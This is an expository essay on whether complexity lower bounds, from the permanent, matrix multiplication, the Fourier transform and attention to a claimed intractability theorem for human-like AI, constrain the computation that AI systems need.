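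The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so one can simplify the matrix first and compute the determinant in roughly $n^3$ steps. The permanent has no such shortcut, and the best known method takes on the order of $2^n$ steps. Suppose the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The permanent then counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

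In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent is harder to compute than the determinant. He considered algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The class VP contains families of polynomials whose circuit size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, including the determinant. The class VNP contains VP, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. The two classes are equal only if the permanent is also in VP.

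Anthropic and then OpenAI, a few hours apart, proved that it is not. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, by Anthropic's proof, algebraic circuits for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix need at least

$$2^{c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

gates, for some constant $c > 0$ and large enough $n$. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, though it grows much more slowly than $2^n$. OpenAI's version has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. Both proofs end in a diagonalization, which Aaronson expects is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier.

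Without a value for the constant $c$, the bound again gives no number. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and logarithms to base 2, it would be about 3 million gates if $c$ were 1, and about 1,700 if $c$ were one-half. The second figure is smaller than the number of steps needed to read the matrix's million entries.

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. VP and VNP resemble P and NP, but the new result doesn't separate P from NP, because an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply the entries of the matrix, whereas a Boolean circuit receives the individual bits of those entries and can combine them in any way. It might therefore compute the permanent in a way that doesn't correspond to any sequence of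 additions and multiplications.

Fortnow gives an example of how different the two settings can be. One can test whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs anything other than zero by running it on random numbers. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits, whether any input makes the output 1, is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers. He adds that the new theorem doesn't imply its closest Boolean counterpart, which would itself be weaker than the statement that NP problems lack small circuits.

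### Would a proof of P ≠ NP help?

Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P and NP are different, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow predicts that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he points out that researchers don't understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to asking a large group of cavemen to reach the moon.

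Eight days earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". He was most impressed that AI systems were now proving lower bounds as well as finding algorithms. He had never expected the new lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Zamir is more cautious. According to Faisal, Zamir suggested, as an illustration, that a chance he had put at 1 percent might have risen to 5 percent after the element distinctness result.

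Fortnow's point about ruling out every algorithm is weaker than it was a month earlier, because the proofs about the permanent also had to rule out infinitely many circuits, including ones nobody had thought of. His better argument is that algebraic circuits are a limited model and that no comparable technique exists for general computation. The element distinctness bound does apply to general Boolean circuits, but it exceeds a linear bound by only a power of a logarithm, whereas the usual route to P ≠ NP requires a bound that exceeds every power of $n$. Even so, the recent pace of discovery makes it hard to be very confident about what will remain unproved for decades.

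For a forecaster, when P ≠ NP might be proved matters less than what the proof would establish. P ≠ NP is an asymptotic statement, so it could be true even if every input anyone ever meets were easy. Fortnow writes that it could be true even if solvers and neural networks handle the problems people care about.

A proof of P ≠ NP with explicit constants could give more than the theorem itself, such as a minimum circuit size for problems with 10,000 variables. Stockmeyer and Meyer got their figure by working out the constants in an argument that others had used only for growth rates, and they believed the same was possible for most of the exponential bounds then known. A proof like the one for element distinctness would not give a minimum size.

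Even then, the number would apply to the hardest cases of an NP-complete problem, which people can't solve either. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proof that this takes $10^{30}$ operations would put no lower bound on human-level performance, because a machine wouldn't need to find the group to match people at the task.

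## Bounds on the operations inside neural networks

The arithmetic inside a neural network, unlike a human skill, is defined precisely enough for a proof, and most of it is matrix multiplication. Each layer of a language model multiplies a matrix of weights (the network's parameters) by a matrix with one column for each token (a word or word fragment) that the model is processing. A lower bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices would therefore also apply to networks that must compute these products in full. OpenAI proved such a bound on 24 November 2026, the day after the proofs about the permanent.

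### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The product of two $n \times n$ matrices has $n^2$ entries, and the schoolbook method computes each as a sum of $n$ products, so it takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on larger matrices if each is split into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on. Doubling $n$ then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, and the total grows as about $n^{2.81}$.

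The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ to which the number of operations for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices can be reduced, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be below 2, since any method has to write down $n^2$ entries. By August 2026, decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371. OpenAI lowered it to below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4 in October, at first only for complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the 9/4 result to every field, meaning every number system with the four usual operations, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

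Many experts expected the exponent to keep falling until it reached 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described an exponent of 2 as the goal mathematicians were approaching. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, though he saw no strong argument either way. Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that a month or so without further progress would have made him suspect that 9/4 was optimal, but that it had never occurred to him that someone would prove it.

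OpenAI's proof is by contradiction. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that an algorithm that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could be used repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than the element distinctness bound allows.

Unlike that bound and the one for the permanent, the matrix multiplication theorem gives a number for any particular size. For every $n$ of at least 2, a circuit that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing needs at least

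$$\frac{n^{9/4}}{2}$$

multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The computer-checked part of the proof covers the exponent but not the constant of one-half.

A width of 4,096 is typical for a language model with several billion parameters. For two matrices of that size, the figures are:

| Method or bound | Multiplications for $n = 4096$ |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook method, $n^3$ | $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ |
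| Strassen's method, applied 12 times | $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| OpenAI's lower bound, $n^{9/4}/2$ | $6.7 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Markus Bläser's earlier lower bound, about $2.5n^2$ | $4.2 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Number of entries in the product, $n^2$ | $1.7 \times 10^{7}$ |

The new bound is 1,024 times lower than the schoolbook method's operation count and about 200 times lower than that of Strassen's algorithm. The October algorithms don't narrow this gap, because their growth rate leaves out a constant factor that could be very large.

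At this size, a theorem that settled a fifty-year-old question raised the proven minimum by a factor of only 1.6. For matrices with fewer than about 600 rows, Bläser's bound is still higher. For three-by-three matrices, the new formula gives a lower bound of only 6 multiplications. *A Lower Bound of 21 for $3\times3$ Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) proves that at least 21 are necessary when the entries are single bits. A method published in 1976 uses 23, and nobody knows whether 21 or 22 would be enough.

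### What the matrix bound leaves out

The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, which can't examine the digits of a number. Computers that use the digits can do several multiplications at once. For example, a computer can find $3 \times 5 + 4 \times 6$ by multiplying 3,004 by 6,005 to get 18,039,020, where the middle digits, 039, are the answer. This takes one multiplication instead of two, but the numbers are longer and take longer to multiply on real hardware. Gasarch notes that nobody has proved a corresponding bound for Boolean circuits. He reports that most people expect the same bound to hold there and a proof to take a long time.

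The theorem also requires exact answers, but neural networks tolerate approximate ones, and many run on numbers rounded to eight bits or fewer. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) states that OpenAI's bound also applies to formulas that come arbitrarily close to the exact product without ever equalling it. But a network needs only a fixed, modest accuracy, and the theorem doesn't establish how much computation that requires.

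Allowing a small chance of error can reduce the number of steps needed to check a matrix product. Rūsiņš Freivalds's test checks whether $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices. It picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, computes $Br$, then $A(Br)$, and compares the result with $Cr$. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most one-half, so twenty independent trials miss an error less than once in a million times. Each trial takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. Chen proved that a check with no chance of error is about as hard as multiplying the matrices, so it takes at least on the order of $n^{9/4}$ steps.

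The theorem is also about circuits that work for any two matrices, whereas a trained network's weights are fixed, so it doesn't exclude a smaller circuit designed for one particular set of weights. When a model writes text for a single user, it produces one token at a time, so it multiplies each weight matrix by a single column. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the schoolbook method does this in 17 million multiplications, a quarter of the bound for the full product.

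Designers can also avoid the large product. Replacing a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix with the product of a 4,096-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-4,096 matrix cuts the number of weights and the multiplications per token by a factor of 32. Other networks use only some of their weight matrices for each token. Both kinds of network compute something different from the original, but if they perform the task as well, the number of operations the original product requires is not a minimum for the task.

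### The Fourier transform

Multiplying by a fixed matrix can take far fewer operations than the direct method requires. The discrete Fourier transform, for example, multiplies $N$ samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, by a particular $N \times N$ matrix to get the strengths of $N$ frequencies. The direct method takes $N^2$ multiplications, but the fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes on the order of $N \log N$ operations. For 4,096 samples, $N^2$ is about 17 million and $N \log_2 N$ is about 49,000.

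For sixty years, the standard way to compute the discrete Fourier transform of $N$ values took on the order of $N \log N$ operations, and there was some reason to think this was the minimum. In a linear circuit, each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that linear circuits need on the order of $N \log N$ gates to compute the transform if none of their constants is larger than 1 in absolute value. Without some restriction of this kind, nobody could prove that the transform needed more than a fixed multiple of $N$ gates.

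The first improvements in autumn 2026 were tiny. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.997. For a million samples, this saves less than 1 percent of the operations, ignoring constant factors.

On the same day as the matrix multiplication bound, OpenAI settled the growth rate for linear circuits. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that at least a constant times $N\sqrt{\log N}$ gates are necessary and that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a constant times $N (\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ are enough. Morgenstern's theorem still holds, so the new circuits must use constants larger than he allowed. Large constants can magnify rounding errors, which could be a problem on real machines. For a million samples, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20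 and its square root about 4.5, so even without overhead the saving would be at most a factor of four or five.

Matrix multiplication requires more computation than most experts had thought, and the Fourier transform requires less than its sixty-year-old benchmark. Expectations about the minimum had therefore been wrong in both directions, and a forecaster using expert opinion in place of a proof would not have known whether to adjust it up or down.

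### Comparing every token with every other

In most language models, one other operation becomes expensive when the text is long. Attention lets each token collect information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is an average of all the values,

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}},$$

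in which a value counts for more if its key matches the query well. Computed directly, this takes $n^2$ comparisons for $n$ tokens, or 10 billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. The input and output contain only a few hundred numbers per token, so it's natural to look for a shortcut.

Sometimes there is one. If all the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ are small, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$, and the top sum becomes roughly

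$$\sum_j v_j + q_i \cdot \sum_j k_j v_j.$$

Neither of the two sums over $j$ depends on $i$, so the network can compute each sum once and use it for every query. Longer polynomials extend this method to somewhat larger numbers. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that when each query and key has on the order of $\log n$ entries, attention takes close to $n$ steps if those entries are much smaller than $\sqrt{\log n}$. They also showed that if the entries reach about $\sqrt{\log n}$, computing attention to high accuracy takes close to $n^2$ steps, assuming a standard hypothesis holds.

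When the queries and keys have large entries, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the best-matching key. Attention then becomes a search for the closest match, so a fast method for attention would also quickly find the closest pair in two lists of vectors. In 2022, Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues had already proved a quadratic lower bound for longer queries and keys.

These results left room for fast methods with modest accuracy. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) ruled out most of them, again under the hypothesis. If all values are between 0 and 1, a program can output one-half everywhere and never be off by more than one-half. The paper proved that, if the hypothesis holds, no method substantially faster than $n^2$ can guarantee a smaller error on every input. Even with the keys prepared in advance, answering each new query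 would still take close to $n$ steps.

All these bounds apply to worst-case inputs. Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that fast approximations can work well on typical text, and conclude that such methods must exploit some structure in the data.

These bounds also apply only to attention, which other kinds of network might not use. In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu instead bounded a task, finding the most similar pair of documents in a large collection. They showed that a transformer, the kind of network built around attention, can do this task, and that under the same kind of hypothesis no method can do it in substantially less than quadratic time. Designs that avoid attention to save computation must therefore fail at the task on some inputs. But people would also fail at it with a million documents, which form 500 billion pairs.

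### After the fall of the hypotheses

Most of these results depend on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns $k$-SAT, a version of 3-SAT with up to $k$ variables in each condition. Trying every assignment of true and false to $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Under SETH, any fixed saving in the exponent, such as a reduction to $2^{0.99n}$ steps, is impossible once $k$ is large enough.

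In October 2026, the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) refuted SETH as well. For any fixed $k$, they take

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, below which OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search, applies here too. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

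Earlier that month, the paper that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis had also refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. It lowered the exponent in the running time from 3 to 2.9995, which saves less than 1 percent for a million points, before constant factors.

The attention bounds depend on an intermediate step in their proofs, which concerns the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. If each vector records which words a document contains, the problem is to decide whether some document in the first list has no words in common with some document in the second. The orthogonal vectors conjecture holds that no method is substantially faster than checking all $n^2$ pairs,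 even when the vectors are only a constant times $\log n$ long.

SETH implies this conjecture. The variables of a 40-variable $k$-SAT problem, for example, can be split into two groups of 20, each with about a million possible assignments. Each assignment gets a vector with a 1 for every condition that it fails to satisfy by itself. Two assignments, one from each group, together solve the problem exactly when no condition has a 1 in both vectors. With $n$ variables, each group has $N = 2^{n/2}$ vectors, so a method that found such a pair in $N^{1.9}$ steps would solve $k$-SAT in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps.

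The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a fast method for $k$-SAT gives no way to handle two arbitrary lists of vectors. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that the October algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors, and the conjecture was still open in early November.

The attention bounds have therefore lost their original support, but they can still be based on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) attribute Duman Keles and colleagues' bound to this conjecture instead of SETH. The bounds of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues depend on the difficulty of finding an approximately closest pair. Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that a substantially faster method for either that problem or orthogonal vectors would give one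 for the other. Alman and Yu's bound can also use the conjecture.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (MIT Hardness Group, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds that relied on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if 3-SAT can't be solved in $2^{n^c}$ steps for any fixed $c$ below 1. This hypothesis dates from 1990 and is compatible with the new algorithms, but it is too coarse to settle whether attention takes $n^2$ or $n^{1.9}$ steps. A version of SETH with no limit on the length of the conditions also remains open, and by the same splitting argument it supports the conjecture for longer vectors.

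It is harder to say how much confidence the orthogonal vectors conjecture deserves. The main argument for it no longer holds, and several similar assumptions that had also withstood decades of attempts to refute them were disproved within a month. The best known method is slightly faster than exhaustive search, but the advantage vanishes as the vectors get longer relative to $\log n$.

Even if the conjecture is true, the quadratic bounds don't strictly apply to any existing model. They assume that the length of the queries and keys grows with the text, while in a real network it is fixed. Huang and Chen give a method whose cost, for any fixed length $d$, grows roughly as

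$$n^{\,2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)}.$$

For $d = 2$ or 3 this is close to $n$. For $d = 128$, a common choice, the exponent is about 1.97. With a million tokens, that would save a factor of 1.5 if there were no overhead. The method's hidden logarithmic factors could easily outweigh that saving.

### Networks with a fixed number of layers

Some lower bounds don't depend on an unproven hypothesis, because they apply only to circuits with a limited number of layers. Chukhin proved the orthogonal vectors conjecture for circuits of "and" and "or" gates with a fixed number of layers, when the vectors are somewhat longer than $\log n$. Such circuits need nearly $n^2$ gates for large $n$, so they can't do much better than checking every pair of vectors. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because a transformer layer can also take averages, which these circuits can't do without a very large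 number of gates.

In 2024 Binghui Peng and colleagues proved a bound for networks that answer questions such as "Who is the mother of Anna's father?" from a list of everyone's father and a list of everyone's mother. A single attention layer must collect information from both lists at once, before Anna's father has been identified. It therefore has to carry forward enough information from the list of mothers to answer for any man he might be.

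An attention layer can carry only a limited amount of information. If it has 32 attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run side by side), and each produces 128 numbers plus the total of its attention weights, all at 16 bits, the layer can carry about 66,000 bits. An arbitrary list that assigns one of $n$ people to each of $n$ people takes $n \log_2 n$ bits, which exceeds 66,000 when $n$ is about 5,400. For longer lists, the layer must get some of the questions wrong, whatever its learned weights are.

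A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can find the father and the second can look up his mother. Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the bound to deeper networks later in 2024. They proved that for any fixed number of layers $L$, there is a chain of $L$ lookups that an $L$-layer transformer reading from left to right can complete only if its width grows as a power of the length of the text. With $L + 1$ layers, a far smaller width is enough.

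Writing out intermediate steps also avoids these limits. A network that first writes the father's name can read it back as part of the text and then look up his mother, using the same layers twice. Alireza Amiri and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for an idealised transformer in which each head attends to only one position, the number of such steps needed to compute parity must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

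The transformer bounds come from the order in which a particular design can move information, so they don't raise the minimum computation needed for the tasks themselves. An ordinary circuit computes the parity of $n$ bits with $n-1$ gates, and a program with the two family lists in memory finds Anna's grandmother with two lookups.

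## A theorem that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

The limits on attention and on layers apply to networks that are already running, but a lower bound could also apply to the search for a suitable network. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved such a bound in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be a decoy at best. ScienceBlog quotes Guest as saying that there will never be enough computing power to create such systems with machine learning, because "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

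### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each pairing a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these generous conditions so that the real task could only be harder.

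Situations are strings of $n$ bits. There are $b$ possible behaviours, and in each situation a fixed number of them, $h$, count as human-like. Given the examples and a memory limit $K$, the AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program, no longer than $K$, whose probability $p$ of choosing a human-like behaviour in a randomly drawn situation satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of a blind guess, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With yes-or-no behaviours, 100-bit situations and a margin of $1/n^2$, a program that is right 50.01 percent of the time meets the requirement. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success, $\delta(n)$, also shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

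### From a learner to an NP-hard problem

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, an artificial problem with no special connection to people. Its inputs are a size limit $k$ and a source of examples, each consisting of $n$ bits and a yes-or-no label. The problem assumes that either some fast program of size at most $k$ always gets the label right, or no program of that size beats a coin flip by more than $2^{-n^{1-\gamma}}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, that margin is about $10^{-151}$. The task is to decide which case holds.

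Suppose that $M$ is a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The following procedure then solves Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Run $M$ on examples from the source, with $k$ as the memory limit, to get a program.
2. Try the program on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer that a perfect program exists if the best score is clearly above one-half, and that none exists otherwise.

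If a perfect program exists, each run of $M$ finds a better-than-chance program with probability at least $\delta(n)$. If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. If the margin over chance is one percentage point, a million fresh examples are plenty to distinguish 51 percent from 50. If no program beats chance, then no program that $M$ outputs does.

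Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Because both his proof and the procedure above use random numbers, the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is that some NP problems stay hard even for algorithms that use random numbers and occasionally err (NP ⊄ BPP).

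Most complexity theorists believe this, and the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't contradict it, because their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. The assumption implies nothing stronger than growth of that kind, so the theorem rules out only learning methods whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. It doesn't give a minimum number of operations for any particular $n$.

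### How much memory the hard cases allow

In Hirahara's hard cases, when a perfect program exists, the label is the parity of certain input bits. Each example gives one equation for the unknown choice of bits, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a choice that fits. Hirahara points out that the difficulty lies in deciding whether a short enough rule exists, since finding a rule is easy.

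A program that lists which of the $n$ bits to use is only slightly longer than $n$ bits. In these cases, the difficulty therefore disappears once $K$ is slightly larger than $n$, which allows the program to be longer than the description of a single situation. Existing systems are already much longer than this. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters stores 16 billion bits. Van Rooij told ScienceBlog that something a person heard half a lifetime ago may matter in a conversation, so the description of a situation might have to include decades of speech. At 20,000 words a day and 17 bits a word, 50 years of speech comes to about 6 billion bits.

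Hirahara notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, some functions are hard to learn even without a tight limit on the program's size. A version of the theorem could use those assumptions instead, but its hard cases would come from cryptography, and it's not obvious that human behaviour resembles them.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes during the proof. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the reduction it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples, because $M$ has to handle whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on those sources. The procedure would then give wrong answers, and no contradiction would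 follow. The proof does establish that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, but Guerzhoy says this was already well known.

Learning theorists often require a learning algorithm to succeed on every distribution of examples. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, counts a class of programs as learnable only if one algorithm can learn every program in the class under every distribution. By that standard, a class is unlearnable if learning fails on a single distribution, even one that never occurs in practice.

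Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the theorem with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nothing in the reduction depends on facts about people, so the same argument would "prove" that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The argument would also "prove" that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish human capacities, which cope with an unlimited range of situations, from skills with a fixed set of rules, such as chess, but the reduction does not use that distinction.

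Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner might exploit. For example, recorded chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that suit convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. Guerzhoy argues that a proof of intractability would have to take such structure into account, and would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. He doesn't claim that the structure makes human behaviour easy to learn.

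One possible repair uses van Rooij and colleagues' claim that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Human behaviour might then include functions as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. He adds that learning may become easy if the examples include the written steps, and that the problem may become artificial if someone removes them. In the extreme case, no learner can predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key used only once. Other people can't predict them either, so a machine can match human performance without doing so. It can treat the messages as random, which fits Fortnow's view in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learned models manage complexity through probability.

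Guerzhoy's objection is correct, so the theorem fails as a claim about people. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim that year in an article on psychology and AI. In a Radboud University news release, Guest makes a different argument, that predicting behaviour is not explaining it, just as people had tide tables long before they understood the tides. This may be a good reason not to treat AI models as theories of the mind, but it doesn't affect how much computation they need.

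### Finding a program and running one

Even a repaired theorem would limit only the computation needed to find a program, not the computation needed to run it. Van Rooij and colleagues let every candidate program run fast so that the difficulty can't come from running it, and their result is compatible with human thought needing little computation. In Hirahara's parity cases, a circuit with fewer than $n$ gates can do what the hidden program does, and all the difficulty is in finding the program. Similarly, finding the combination to a six-digit lock can take a million tries, but using it takes one. Gil Kalai made a similar suggestion to Aaronson, that a compact program might pass the Turing test but take exponential resources to find.

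The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the computation needed for inference. A lower bound on the search could still be useful to a forecaster, because training is a search, but such a bound is awkward to state. For any single target, some method ignores the examples and prints the finished program, which takes about as many steps as the program has symbols. Guerzhoy makes the related point that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

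A lower bound on finding a program excludes such methods only if it covers a range of targets that the learner can't tell apart in advance. Applying such a bound to human behaviour would require specifying what the engineer doesn't yet know about people, which changes as research continues and as finished models become available to copy.

### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like people using a limited amount of computation. At Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second, a brain performs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in its first 20 years. Ingenia may use any method, including whatever a child's brain does. So if the theorem covered human behaviour, it would imply that children's learning is intractable too.

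One could reply that children don't start from nothing, because evolution gave them brains suited to the task, while Ingenia has no such brain. This is reasonable, but it supports Guerzhoy's main point, because it implies that a learner with the right starting structure can succeed where a fully general one would fail. Whether engineers can find such a structure with feasible resources is an empirical question.

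The reply also moves the difficulty to evolution, which had to find the structure. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept the unlikely event. It seems even easier to doubt that the task is intractable, since the only proof offered is about arbitrary distributions.

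Van Rooij and colleagues treat evolution separately. They say complexity theory can help assess claims about what can evolve, but their theorem is about an engineer who works from samples of human behaviour, which evolution never had. Evolution's success is also weak evidence that the search needs little computation, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. In any case, an asymptotic theorem could not rule out a single success of that kind.

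### What existing systems show

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI systems already seem human-like. They answer that the systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, that rigorous tests reveal this, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. No finite set of tests can contradict a theorem about growth rates, but for the same reason, the theorem doesn't predict that a particular system will make any errors on situations of a particular size.

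They also write, wrongly at least for language, that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Suppose the situations are passages of English with the next word missing, and only the writer's own word counts as correct. A blind guess from a list of 50,000 words is right once in 50,000 tries. A program that always answers "the" is right about once in 20, however long the passages are, so it meets the standard with almost no learning. The standard is hard to meet only when the correct answers look like coin flips to any learner that can't find the hidden rule. The reduction relies on such cases, but ordinary human behaviour is much more predictable.

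Van Rooij and colleagues also concluded that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", but it has scaled up considerably since. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved more than half of the First Proof problems, which were drawn from mathematical research. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had also proved the lower bounds for the permanent and for matrix multiplication. These results are strong evidence against the forecast drawn from the theorem, though they don't refute the theorem itself, which is about arbitrary distributions.

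These results also separate "human-like" from "human-level", which van Rooij and colleagues treat together. In AI-by-Learning, a program succeeds by doing what people do. A program that proves a theorem no person had managed to prove is not imitating people, but a forecaster would care about it at least as much. So even a valid lower bound on the computation needed to learn to imitate people would not establish how much is needed to do their work equally well.

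## Text compression and the storage that knowledge needs

For one resource, the length of a compressed message, a lower bound that holds against every possible method has existed since 1948. Lossless compression turns a file into a shorter one from which a program can restore every character. Shannon proved that its limit is the entropy of the source. If a source produces independent symbols with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy is

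$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a thousand tosses fit into about 470 bits on average. No code can do noticeably better, because the thousand tosses have about $2^{469}$ likely outcomes, and there aren't enough shorter codes to give each outcome its own.

In text, each letter depends on the letters before it, so the entropy per letter is the average uncertainty about the next letter given everything earlier. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. Accounting for the frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.03 bits, pairs of letters lower it to 3.32, and triples to about 3.1. Nobody can tabulate the frequencies of 100-character blocks, because there are about $10^{143}$ possible blocks.

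### Guessing and betting on the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people in place of the missing tables, because people know the statistics of their language without having counted them. A subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar text in turn, continuing until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. In a similar test, the subject already knew the preceding 100 characters, and the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

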